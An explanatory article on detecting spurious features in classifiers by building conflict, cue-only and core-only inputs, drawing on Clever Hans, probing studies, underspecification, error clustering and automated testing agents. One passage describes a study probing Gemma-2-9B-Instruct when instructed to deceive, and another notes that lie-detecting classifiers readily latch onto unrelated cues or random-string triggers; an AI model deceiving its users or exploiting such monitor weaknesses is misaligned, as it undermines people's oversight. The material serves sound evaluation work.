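# Finding spurious features in deployed classifiers by testing them outside their training distribution

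## What spurious features are and why ordinary test data misses them

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers judge it by its accuracy on held-out data, which consists of labelled examples that come from the same source as the training examples but that the model has not seen. A classifier can do well on that test by relying on a cue unrelated to its task, as long as the cue is correlated with the right answer in the data. Researchers call such a cue a spurious feature, or a shortcut. To find one, a tester builds inputs in which the cue does not match the right answer and checks which one the classifier follows. This is narrower than red-teaming or a general audit, which look for failures of any cause.

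The method is older than computing. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1907) describes his tests of a horse named Hans. The horse's owner, a schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had taught it to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to add, read, name musical notes and keep track of the calendar. A commission looked for tricks in 1904 and found none.

Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner, both of which the usual demonstrations held constant. When people showed Hans cards with numerals on them, he tapped the right number in 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew it and in 8% of the 49 in which nobody present did. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Pfungst alternated trials with and without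 knowledge of the answer to rule out tiredness or an unfamiliar set-up as the cause of the failures.

The cue was a small movement. Questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right count they jerked their heads up, often by so little that onlookers missed it, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made the movement on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans answered 14.

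More ordinary demonstrations could not have revealed this. In each one, the questioner knew the answer and stood in view, so the head movement came at the right count, and a horse that could add would have behaved just like a horse that watched heads. Changing the questioner did not help much either. Questioners who knew the answer tended to make the same movement whoever they were, so the fact that Hans responded more or less readily to about forty people was not good evidence against a signal.

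Only partly blocking Hans's view also misled people. An earlier pair of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had looked round the edge. Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see, which brings the score for "unseen" trials to about 53% and makes it look as if Hans did not depend on visual cues. Machine-learning researchers have since borrowed the name, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses "Clever Hans" behaviour to mean solving a task by unintended cues.

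### The basic terms

The *training distribution* is the population of inputs and labels from which the developers drew the training examples. Ordinary held-out data also comes from it. An *out-of-distribution input* is one that is rare or absent in this population. Such an input can look ordinary. For example, a familiar bird against a familiar background is out-of-distribution if the two rarely occur together.

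A *core feature* is a property of the input that determines the right label under the task's definition. A *spurious feature* is one that was correlated with the label in the training data but has no bearing on the right answer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions a well-known case in which networks meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals. The state of the lungs is the core feature, and the token is spurious. If the task were to identify the hospital, the token would be core, so nobody can tell from the data alone whether a feature is spurious.

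An *over-weighted feature* is a less clear-cut case, because it carries some real evidence about the label but influences the classifier more than that evidence warrants in deployment. For example, skin texture is real evidence about an animal's species, but a classifier that gave it too much weight might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*). Researchers disagree about how heavily image classifiers depend on texture.

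*Reliance* is how much the classifier's output changes when a feature is changed and the rest of the input is held fixed. Relying on a shortcut is not necessarily a mistake. Hermann and colleagues point out that when the shortcut and the core feature are correlated, even the best possible classifier for the training data relies on the shortcut to some degree. They therefore define bias as the model's reliance minus the optimal classifier's. (They measure reliance slightly differently, by comparing how closely the model's decisions track each feature.) But their optimal classifier is optimal for the training distribution. In deployment, the shortcut may predict the label much less well, so a model with no bias by their measure can still rely on it too much.

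*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses a common formal set-up that splits the input into a core part, which depends on the class label *y*, and a spurious part, which depends on a second label *b*. The two labels are statistically dependent in the training distribution but independent in the test distribution. For a bird classifier, *y* would be the kind of bird and *b* the kind of background.

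### Correlated, readable, used

People often infer that a model uses a feature because the feature correlates with the label in the data, or because an analyst can read it off the model's internal activity. Neither inference is safe, because both can be true of a feature the model doesn't use.

A feature's correlation with a label is a property of the dataset, so it is the same for every classifier trained on that dataset. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, includes a screen to distinguish features the classifier uses from those that only correlate with a label. The screen selects training examples that contain the feature but don't have the label it usually accompanies, then measures how often the classifier predicts that label anyway. If the rate is significantly higher than for examples without the feature, *UNMASK* tests the feature further with edited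 inputs. Otherwise, it discards the feature, however strong the correlation.

Assuming that a model uses any property readable from its internal activity is a subtler mistake, because readability is at least a fact about the model. Researchers usually test for it with a probe, a small separate classifier that learns to predict a property from that activity. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the judgement. A probe still recovered the tense of other sentences from these models with around 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For one design, the probe's accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the information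 came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. In a further comparison on the ordinary task, starting the same design from random word vectors cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

The mismatch can also run in the other direction. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, took an image classifier trained to count objects and replaced its internal activity at chosen positions with activity from a different image. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the positions that held objects with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing the activity there left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly at those positions, but replacing the activity changed the answer.

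In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it answered "True" or "False" to factual statements after being instructed to deceive. They broke the model's activity into component features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both a truth probe and the model's answer flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features therefore had a small effect, but an analyst who relied on the probe alone would have badly misjudged which features drove the answers.

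A tester needs to know whether the model uses a feature, and can check this directly by changing the input and watching the output, without seeing inside the model.

### A classifier with two cues

An example shows how a classifier can follow a spurious cue and why held-out accuracy doesn't reveal it. Suppose there are two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and the classifier sees two cues, each also +1 or −1. The core cue *c* is a noisy reading of the core feature, say a bird's outline in a blurred photograph, and matches the label 90% of the time. The spurious cue *s*, say the background, matches the label 95% of the time in the training distribution. The two cues are independent given the label.

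The best way to combine independent cues is an old result, which Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, state for a panel of experts: an expert who is right with probability *p* gets the weight ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The reason is that each cue multiplies the odds in favour of the class it points to. A cue that is right 90% of the time multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and one that is right 95% of the time by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

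score = 2.20*c* + 2.94*s*, where 2.20 = ln 9 and 2.94 = ln 19

The classifier predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Because 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the score always has the same sign as *s*, even when the cues disagree. Its accuracy on held-out data is therefore 95%. If the background stops carrying information about the label, *s* matches the label only half the time, and accuracy drops to 50%. A classifier that used only *c* would still get 90%.

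Examining the held-out data more closely does not reveal the problem, even though the cues disagree on 14% of the inputs (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95). On those inputs, *s* is right 68% of the time and *c* only 32%. Judged by the labels alone, following *s* is the correct policy, and recognizing it as a mistake requires knowing what the classifier is meant to detect.

Three kinds of input separate the core feature from the suspected spurious feature. In a *conflict input*, the two features point to different classes. A *cue-only input* contains the suspected spurious feature but not the core feature, and a *core-only input* contains the core feature but not the suspected spurious one. The table gives the score for each kind of input, with an absent feature counted as 0. The last column is for a classifier that ignores *c*.

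| Input | *c* | *s* | Score using both cues | Score using *s* alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cues agree | +1 | +1 | +5.14 | +2.94 |
| Conflict | +1 | −1 | −0.75 | −2.94 |
| Cue-only | absent | +1 | +2.94 | +2.94 |
| Core-only | +1 | absent | +2.20 | 0 |

(The scores come from the unrounded weights.)

The two-cue classifier does use the core feature. Its weight on *c* is three-quarters of its weight on *s*, and reversing *c* moves the score by 4.39 whatever *s* is. But that is never enough to change the class, so a tester who ran only conflict inputs and recorded only the predicted class would see it match *s* every time and might well conclude that the classifier does not use *c*. On the core-only input, the two-cue classifier picks the right class with a score that corresponds to 90% confidence, while the classifier that uses *s* alone has no cue available. If the tester can see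 scores, the conflict input also separates the two classifiers. The two-cue classifier scores −0.75, which corresponds to 68% confidence in the class that *s* points to, and the classifier that uses *s* alone scores −2.94, which corresponds to 95%.

Pfungst in effect used all three kinds of input. The large blinders hid the signal but left the question, which made the input core-only. Stooping without asking anything was a cue-only input, and Hans still tapped. Asking for 3 + 4 and signalling at 14 was a conflict input. Hans belongs in the last column because he got only 6% right with the blinders on.

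Neural networks' results can be much closer to those in the column before it. Kirichenko and colleagues worked with Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images, about 5%, show a bird against a mismatched background. The researchers trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on data of this kind. Its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 73.8%. When they put the birds on plain grey, which makes core-only inputs, the worst-group accuracy was 93.7%. With no mismatched images in training, the two figures were 38.4% and 94%. They also found that the network's score for an image was roughly the score for the bird plus the score for the background, which matches the additive form of the two-cue example.

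The networks in that experiment had already been trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, which presumably helped them recognise birds. The same researchers also ran a harder test without that advantage. They stacked two small images, with an easy one on top as the spurious feature and a harder one below as the core feature. When the top image matched the label perfectly in training, the network scored 0% on the worst conflict group. Yet in two of the three versions, a new final layer fitted to the network's internal features on balanced data classified those images well, which shows that those features contained the core feature even though the network hardly used it.

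The table counts an absent cue as a neutral 0, which is too simple for the stacked images. When the top image is a handwritten 0 or 1 and the tester blacks it out, the blank may look like a 1 to the classifier, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. A low core-only score can then result from how the tester removed the cue.

In the two-cue example *s* was the better predictor, but networks can also favour a weaker predictor if it is easier to extract. Hermann and colleagues built datasets with a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that predicted it no better, then made the shortcut easier to extract, for instance by scaling up its signal. They call this ease of extraction availability. When the shortcut was available enough, networks favoured it even when it was the weaker predictor. Deeper networks showed more of this bias than shallow ones, and linear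 models showed little. The effect also appeared in a ResNet-18 classifying images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. It over-relied on the shortcut shape when that shape was four times the size of the other, even where the shortcut predicted the label less well. A tester should therefore not rule out a feature just because another one predicts the label better.

### Underspecification

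In the two-cue example, the training data clearly favours *s*. Any procedure that maximises held-out accuracy will produce a classifier at least as accurate as one that follows *s*, and retraining will not change that. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. One of their examples is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had used the ink to mark lesions they judged cancerous, and their judgement may have drawn on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate classifier for the training data had to use the ink.

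Their own subject is another cause of the same problem, underspecification. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many different models with equally good held-out accuracy. If both cues in the example matched the label every time in training, then *c* alone, *s* alone and any positive mixture of them would all score 100% on held-out data, and nothing in the data would favour one over another. If *s* later became uninformative, the classifier that uses *c* alone would still score 100%, but the one that uses *s* alone would score 50%. Which one the developer gets can depend on the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as a network's starting weights.

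D'Amour and colleagues showed this in several kinds of system. In one experiment, they trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. The versions came from five pretraining runs, each followed by 20 separate rounds of further training, and differed only in their random seeds. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on ordinary test data. The researchers then used template sentences that refer to one of the two people by profession and whose wording settles the answer regardless of gender. For each profession, they measured how much the pronoun's gender shifted the model's probability of choosing it, and they correlated those shifts with the share of women in that job in the US. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the versions. Earlier work comparing different types of model had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing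 the seed alone produced about as much variation as changing the type of model.

Ordinary accuracy barely predicted which versions had the stronger association. The rank correlation between the two was 0.08, with zero well inside the 95% interval. A developer therefore cannot use test scores to pick the version with the weaker association, but choosing that version does not mean accepting lower accuracy.

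A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had found a far wider spread on a different task. They trained 100 versions of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, all of which scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary data. On pairs that swap subject and object, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

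The idea is still in use. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) applies it to models of financial time series, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) finds the smallest test that can distinguish two models when ordinary data cannot.

D'Amour and colleagues advise reading a result of this kind as a statement about one trained model, not about its architecture or training method. If the developer retrains a deployed classifier with the same code and data and it reaches the same accuracy, the old result still does not carry over, so the tester has to run the inputs again.

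## Choosing which features to test

A tester can build a conflict input only for a cue that someone has thought of, but the first guess can be broad. Before Pfungst knew which movement mattered, he tested whether Hans needed to see the questioner. For a classifier, candidates can come from people who know how the developers collected the data, from the training data itself, from errors the classifier has already made, or from an automated search that only submits inputs and reads scores.

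### How the data came about

Spurious cues often enter a dataset through work routines, so people who know those routines can suggest features to test without examining the model. Developers who follow the checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) look for variables that could not plausibly cause the outcome but occur alongside it because of workflow, equipment or institutional habit. One example is an instrument that surgeons use mostly at one stage of a disease.

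Written records help in choosing features to test because people cannot see some cues in the images. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) examined more than 100 recorded features of patients, scanners and imaging protocols in a collection of breast MRI scans. One was the strength of the scanner's magnet, 1.5 or 3 tesla. People cannot tell the two kinds of image apart by eye, but networks learned to separate them almost perfectly.

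A tester with no specific feature in mind can hide a whole region of the input. In *Mask of Truth*, models trained on full chest X-rays did better on images with the lungs hidden than on images showing only the lungs, for every condition tested. One condition was an enlarged heart, which is visible outside the lungs, but another was pneumonia, which affects the lungs themselves, so that result suggests a spurious cue. A test like this narrows the search to a region but doesn't identify the cue.

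A spurious feature that misled one model is also a good candidate to test in another model trained on the same data. Across 89 image models, the biases towards spurious features in each class were highly correlated, and they depended far more on the training data than on the training method.

### Patterns in the training data

A tester who has the training data can count how often each word occurs with each label. *Competency Problems* (2021) assumes that no single word should carry information about the label in a language-understanding task, and flags words that do. If two labels are equally common, a word should occur with each about half the time. Suppose a word occurs in 400 examples and 260 of them, or 65%, have the same label. One standard error is √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points, so the word is six standard errors away from half. A word with the same label in 13 of 20 examples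 also reaches 65%, but that is only 1.3 standard errors away and could easily be chance. Because the assumption is strict, some flagged words will be harmless and others will be over-weighted rather than spurious. For example, "dreadful" in a film review is legitimate evidence that the review is negative.

Counting words finds only cues that consist of words. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searches more broadly with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many components, which often correspond to recognisable properties of text. In 10,000 examples from the training data of the language model Tulu 3, mathematical content in the request correlated with a "hope" component in the response, because answers to mathematical problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". In tests of the model, a problem with several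 parts and a character in it could trigger the phrase even when the request was about coding. Tulu 3 is not a classifier, but a tester could look for correlations between components and class labels in the same way.

Neither search can establish that a correlation is spurious, because data alone can't show this. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) makes the same argument about judgements of written work. Statistics can still remove duplicates from the list. If a candidate predicts the label only because it accompanies a cue already listed, the correlation disappears among examples with the same value of that cue. The *UNMASK* screen can then drop candidates that the classifier doesn't seem to follow.

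### Clusters of errors

A classifier that relies on a cue makes mistakes where the cue is misleading, so its mistakes may have the cue in common. An error slice is a group of inputs on which a model does unusually badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) finds error slices in three steps. It first uses a model trained on matched images and text to convert each input into a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. It then clusters the inputs by position, true label and predicted label together, so that a cluster tends to contain one kind of error. Finally, it searches a large set of phrases for the one closest to each cluster. The method needs labelled data and the classifier's outputs, but not its internals.

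Domino found the known problem group in 36% of 1,235 test settings, 12 percentage points better than earlier methods. For groups that came from a spurious correlation, however, the much simpler method of sorting inputs by true class and predicted class did better. The two-cue example suggests why. That classifier always follows the background, so it errs only when the background is wrong, and all the land birds it calls water birds are on water. Looking through that one cell of the table of errors would be enough to see the pattern.

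Clustering errors fails if the cue matches the label in every available example, because relying on the cue then causes no errors. Clustering methods also vary a lot in accuracy. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared methods on four datasets with known problem groups. For each group, they took the best-matching cluster and counted how many of its ten most typical members belonged to the group. On ordinary networks, Domino averaged between 44% and 75%, depending on the dataset. Their own method reached 78% to 100%, but it works only on concept bottleneck models, which few testers of a deployed classifier will have. These models first predict named concepts, such as "medium size", and then predict the class from those concepts.

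Konforti and colleagues' results on Waterbirds also show the risk of naming a cue too quickly. The model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water. One cluster of its errors contained birds it had wrongly classified as medium-sized, and about 94% of the training images labelled "medium size" were of water birds. A tester who listed only the background as a cue would have missed the role of size. When choosing which clusters to examine, they prioritise those whose members resemble each other and get the same wrong class, and rank very small clusters lower.

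Someone still has to say what the members of a cluster have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 people with some training in machine learning to describe clusters for an object-recognition model, then checked the descriptions on other images. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual. For clusters from Domino, 73% of descriptions were correct, compared with 49% for a second clustering method and 35% for random sets of errors. The second method was not significantly better than random. Three people saw each cluster, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the clusters.

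People's descriptions that fitted at least 15 of a cluster's 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all clusters. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because the methods look for errors. A cluster might show a dozen trains in snow that the model missed, even though it recognises hundreds of other trains in snow. A cluster's description is therefore a candidate to test on inputs that the clustering did not select.

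Other work tries to reduce the labour. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) selects which errors of a toxic-comment classifier to show an annotator. For several groups of errors, it needed only 2–10% of the labels that mark which errors belong together. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model proposes kinds of failure and a vision-language model checks them against regions of the image.

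### Agents that propose and test cues

An automated search can find features to test without a collection of errors. *UNBOX* (2026) uses only a classifier's output probabilities. It generates images that score highly for a class, and a vision-language model describes them. For a Waterbirds classifier, the descriptions included "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds.

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built SAIA, an agent that also tests what it proposes. It uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write short programs that carry out experiments. The agent starts with a classifier and the name of a class, such as "vase". It can score an image, fetch the real images that score highest, generate images from a description, edit them, and summarise what a set of images has in common.

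The agent first lists attributes that might affect the score. It then tests them by generating or editing images, for instance changing the colour of a suit, and reading the scores. It revises the list and tests again until it reaches a conclusion.

To test the agent's conclusion on new images, a separate copy of the language model writes ten image descriptions that should score high and ten that should score low. All twenty include the object, but only the first ten include the suspected attribute. An image generator draws them and the classifier scores them. If the two average scores are too close, the agent gets the images and scores back and begins another round. In one run, the agent concluded that a teddy-bear classifier favoured educational settings. The new images showed that high scores coincided with a child interacting with the bear, so the agent tested that instead. Most runs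 stopped after two to four rounds. The limit was ten rounds, which cost about $3 in total, and each round took 10 to 20 minutes.

To see how often the agent was right, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with planted cues, so they already knew what each one relied on. The cues fell into 18 categories, including colours, materials, settings and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each classifier combines an object detector with a detector for the planted cue. If an image shows a bird but no beach, for example, the classifier lowers the score for "bird". The researchers then measured how well each of the agent's conclusions predicted whether 20 new images would score high or low.

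SAIA's conclusions predicted the scores better than a description based only on the highest-scoring images. They also did better than those of MAIA, a similar agent that experiments but does not check its conclusion, and better than the best of ten runs of such an agent. SAIA's results generally improved from round to round. Measuring how well conclusions predict scores favours SAIA somewhat, because this is nearly the same as its own check, but the best of the ten runs was chosen by the same measure and still scored lower. A more independent comparison used GPT-4 to judge which of two descriptions was closer to the planted cue. When the model had been made to rely strongly on that cue, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description about 60% of the time, a modest improvement over the 50% that would be a tie.

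The agent did worse on cues that run against stereotype, such as when an apron classifier responds more strongly to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues think the language model's learned associations limit which cues the agent tests. The image generator was also biased. When asked for a person wearing a tie, it almost always drew a man, so the agent had few pictures of women in ties for comparison and needed more rounds to discover that a tie classifier relied on men.

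They also ran SAIA on two widely used models, first with generated images and then with real photographs. CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption, gave higher scores to teachers in classrooms. YOLOv8, an object detector trained for driving scenes, gave higher scores to pedestrians when there was a crosswalk. On generated images, pedestrians scored an average of 0.54 with a crosswalk and 0.33 without. On real photographs the gap was wider, at 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without. For teachers, the scores were 0.22 in classrooms and 0.17 elsewhere on generated images, and the gap narrowed to 0.25 and 0.23 on real photographs. The real photographs were not matched pairs, so the pedestrians without crosswalks may also have been smaller or further away. The crosswalk is still a strong candidate for a controlled test, while the classroom is a weaker one because its gap narrowed.

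### Why finding one cue tends to end the search

Li and colleagues also built ten models with two planted cues each. Five responded fully only when both cues were present, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both cues in four of them. The other five responded fully to either cue, and SAIA found both in only one. MAIA did not find both cues in any of the ten models.

The researchers suggest that the agent stops once it has found one cue, which the check on fresh images would allow. Suppose the agent has concluded that a bench classifier relies on wood, and that one in ten benches in the fresh images, wooden or not, is on a beach. A full response scores 1 and a weak one scores 0. If either cue is enough for a full response, the wooden benches average 1.0 and the others 0.1, so the conclusion passes even though it leaves out the beach. If the classifier needs both cues, only the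 wooden benches on a beach score 1. The averages are then 0.1 and 0, so the conclusion fails and the agent keeps looking.

Early stopping only partly explains the results, however. In three of the five either-cue models, the agent found neither cue. It sometimes settled on a feature that tends to appear with a planted cue. For example, it concluded that the bench classifier favoured "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which are often wooden.

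A tester who has just found one convincing cue can avoid stopping the search too early by removing that cue from every image and searching again. The effect of the beach, for example, is easy to see among benches that are not wooden. Li and colleagues propose a branching search that would make the agent do something similar.

### Ranking the candidates

Test inputs take work to build, so a long list of candidate features should be ranked. A feature should be tested early if it often suggests the wrong label in deployment, if the resulting errors are harmful, and if the model is likely to have learned it. The tester has to estimate frequency and harm from the setting where the classifier is used. There is experimental evidence on how readily models learn a given feature.

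When several cues predict the label equally well, networks tend to choose among them in a consistent order. For example, *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that networks prefer colour to orientation. What Hermann and colleagues call availability partly explains this order. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a way to calculate availability. For handwritten digits with an added patch, the calculated availability was higher when the patch was larger.

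In realistic data, features can differ widely in how much they reduce a model's test accuracy. Won and colleagues arranged their MRI data so that one feature at a time matched the tumour label perfectly in training, then tested the models on patients for whom it did not. A ResNet-50's test accuracy was 52%, close to guessing, when the feature was magnet strength or whether the image was upside down. Its accuracy was 71% to 74% when the feature was ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery. Models trained without a planted feature scored 77% to 82%. Ranking the five features by correlation alone would not have shown these differences, because all five predicted the training label perfectly.

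Experiments on the small language model Qwen3-1.7B went further and gave each cue a number, its *feature strength*. The researchers took 37 properties of text and trained classifiers on data in which two of them always coincided. For example, all the computer code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. They then tested on Spanish prose and English code to see which property the classifier followed, and by how much. From the results they worked out a strength for each property, much as chess ratings come from the results of games:

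log-odds in favour of A's class over B's ≈ strength of A − strength of B

A difference of 5 would mean odds of about 150 to 1 that the classifier follows A. When the researchers left out one pair and predicted its winner from the rest, they were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuned classifiers, where the whole model is trained further, and 96.5% with probes. Language was among the strongest properties, while lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lying could therefore easily learn something else that occurs alongside it, so it is worth testing a long list of candidate features.

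A property's strength in probes and its strength in fine-tuned classifiers had a rank correlation of only 0.63 across the 37 properties. A probe mostly followed whichever property shifted the model's average internal activity more. Fine-tuned classifiers could also learn a short trigger, such as one random string of characters, that hardly shifts the average. A ranking from probes is therefore a poor guide to what to test in a fine-tuned classifier. Rankings from other fine-tuned models are a better guide, since they correlated at 0.82 to 0.92 across four further language models. The ranking held only partly when six properties competed at once. The researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their many conclusions was wrong, but they were about 80% confident in the overall picture.

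### A worked example

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to find collapsed lungs on emergency chest X-rays so that doctors see those patients sooner. Earlier work on chest X-rays suggests several features to test. One is the presence of a chest drain, which is a treatment for a collapsed lung. Eyuboglu and colleagues mention detectors that relied on drains, and *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* notes that in one earlier dataset, about half the images with a collapsed lung also showed a drain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment, can act as shortcuts in detecting COVID-19. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* cites COVID-19 detectors that relied on text markers. Age and sex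 should also be tested, because young men are more prone to a spontaneous collapse and the classifier may give these features too much weight.

The figures below are invented, and assume that 20 in every 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung and that missing one is as bad as 50 false alarms. The "misses" column counts collapsed lungs for which the cue wrongly suggests a healthy patient, such as those of new patients who do not have a drain yet. The "false alarms" column counts other X-rays for which the cue wrongly suggests a collapsed lung. The score is the chance that the classifier relies on the cue, multiplied by (50 × misses + false alarms). This is a worst case, because it assumes that a classifier that relies on the cue gets all of these X-rays wrong.

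| Cue | Possible misses | Possible false alarms | Chance of reliance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | 15 | 10 | 0.5 | 380 |
| Contrast and sharpness typical of portable machines | 5 | 300 | 0.6 | 330 |
| Age and sex | 8 | 150 | 0.1 | 55 |
| "Urgent" stamp on the image | 2 | 20 | 0.3 | 36 |

We estimate that the classifier is most likely to rely on contrast and sharpness because they affect the whole image, as magnet strength did in the MRI experiments. We think it is least likely to rely on age and sex because the patient characteristics in those experiments had much less effect.

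The drain ranks first only because misses count for so much. If a miss were as bad as 10 false alarms, the drain would score 80 and the portable machine 210. The two switch places when a miss is as bad as about 39 false alarms, so the tester should ask the doctors how they weigh the two errors before ranking the features. The stamp ranks last because nearly all images of collapsed lungs still have it. If the hospital stopped using stamps, all 20 of those images would lack one and the score would rise to 300, so a plan to stop using them is a reason to test the stamp early.

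## Building the test inputs

Suppose the hospital tests the chest drain first. It needs X-rays that show a drain without a collapsed lung, or a collapsed lung without a drain. It can search its archive for them, cover up the drain in images that have one, paste a drain into images that don't, or have a generative model redraw the image. For a text classifier, testers could write sentences from a template or change a few words. These methods trade realism against control. The classifier could certainly encounter an archive image in use, but that image differs from others in many ways at once. An edited image can differ from its original in little except the drain, though the classifier may respond to traces of the editing.

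### Collecting natural examples

Some patients in the archive have a collapsed lung but no drain yet, so their X-rays are core-only inputs. Others still have the drain after the lung has re-expanded, so theirs are cue-only inputs. These images are unaltered, so the classifier would make the same errors on them in deployment. But the tester can't control how the patients differ in other ways. Patients with a drain and a re-expanded lung have recently been very ill, and staff may well have X-rayed them in bed with a portable machine, which is another cue on the list. Natural examples are therefore poor for separating cues that occur together, though they work well for showing that a cue causes real errors.

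In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) built Spurious ImageNet, a set of natural cue-only images for classifiers that sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They found candidate features inside a ResNet-50, a network that computes the score for each class as a weighted sum of 2,048 internal features. For each class, they applied principal component analysis to the weighted features of its training images to find the main directions in which the images differ. One direction for "hummingbird" corresponded to bird feeders, which are fully visible in 15% of that class's training images and partly visible in another 15%.

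For each direction, the researchers started from a plain grey image and changed the pixels to increase that direction's contribution to the class score. If the result showed a feeder and no bird, and the network still classified it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder alone was probably enough for that classification. The method works only with a network trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to its input, because with an ordinary network the generated image looks like noise. One person then examined ten directions per class, using each direction's generated image, the five training images with the largest contributions, and heatmaps of the regions responsible. Reviewing all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person removed doubtful cases, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

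The researchers chose 100 of these features, each from a different class. For each feature, they used the network to rank photographs from OpenImages, a collection of 9 million, by how strongly they showed it. Two people selected images they agreed contained the feature but not the class object. Each image also had to mislead at least two of four classifiers. The finished set has 75 images per feature, or 7,500 images.

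Because of that last condition, a classifier's error rate on the set does not indicate how often feeders mislead it in general. Neuhaus and colleagues instead report the chance that a classifier gives a higher class probability to a random test image of the class than to a random cue-only image. A score of 1 means the classifier separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Averaged over the 100 classes, the robust ResNet-50 scored 0.63, and three more accurate networks trained only on ImageNet scored 0.80 to 0.88. Training first on a larger version of ImageNet raised one of the three from 0.85 to 0.92, perhaps because that version has separate classes for some of the cues, such as bird feeders and flags. Even so, classes such as "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected.

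Selecting images that mislead four particular networks may also make the set harder for similar networks than for others. However, a small check suggests that the selection did not create the effect. The researchers collected ten images each of bird feeders without hummingbirds, canals or buildings without gondolas, and US flags without flagpoles, and used no network to choose them. The robust ResNet-50 predicted the spurious class for 6 of the feeder images, 8 of the canal or building images, and 7 of the flag images.

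Later work found similar errors in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For each of 380 kinds of object, *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched a web-scale image collection for pictures in which a model reported the object when it was not there. An object detector replaced the human labellers. For three models, the search found about 950,000 such images in more than 19,000 clusters. Some clusters had an obvious explanation, such as empty mountainsides where a model reported the ptarmigans that live in such places, but others would have been hard to guess, such as pictures of beads in which a model reported a leopard.

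The researchers also made a benchmark from 1,341 hand-checked images that had misled two other models. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, correctly reported that the object was absent in 76.7% of them, and PaliGemma 2 did so in 40.9%. Both had scored above 92% on an older benchmark.

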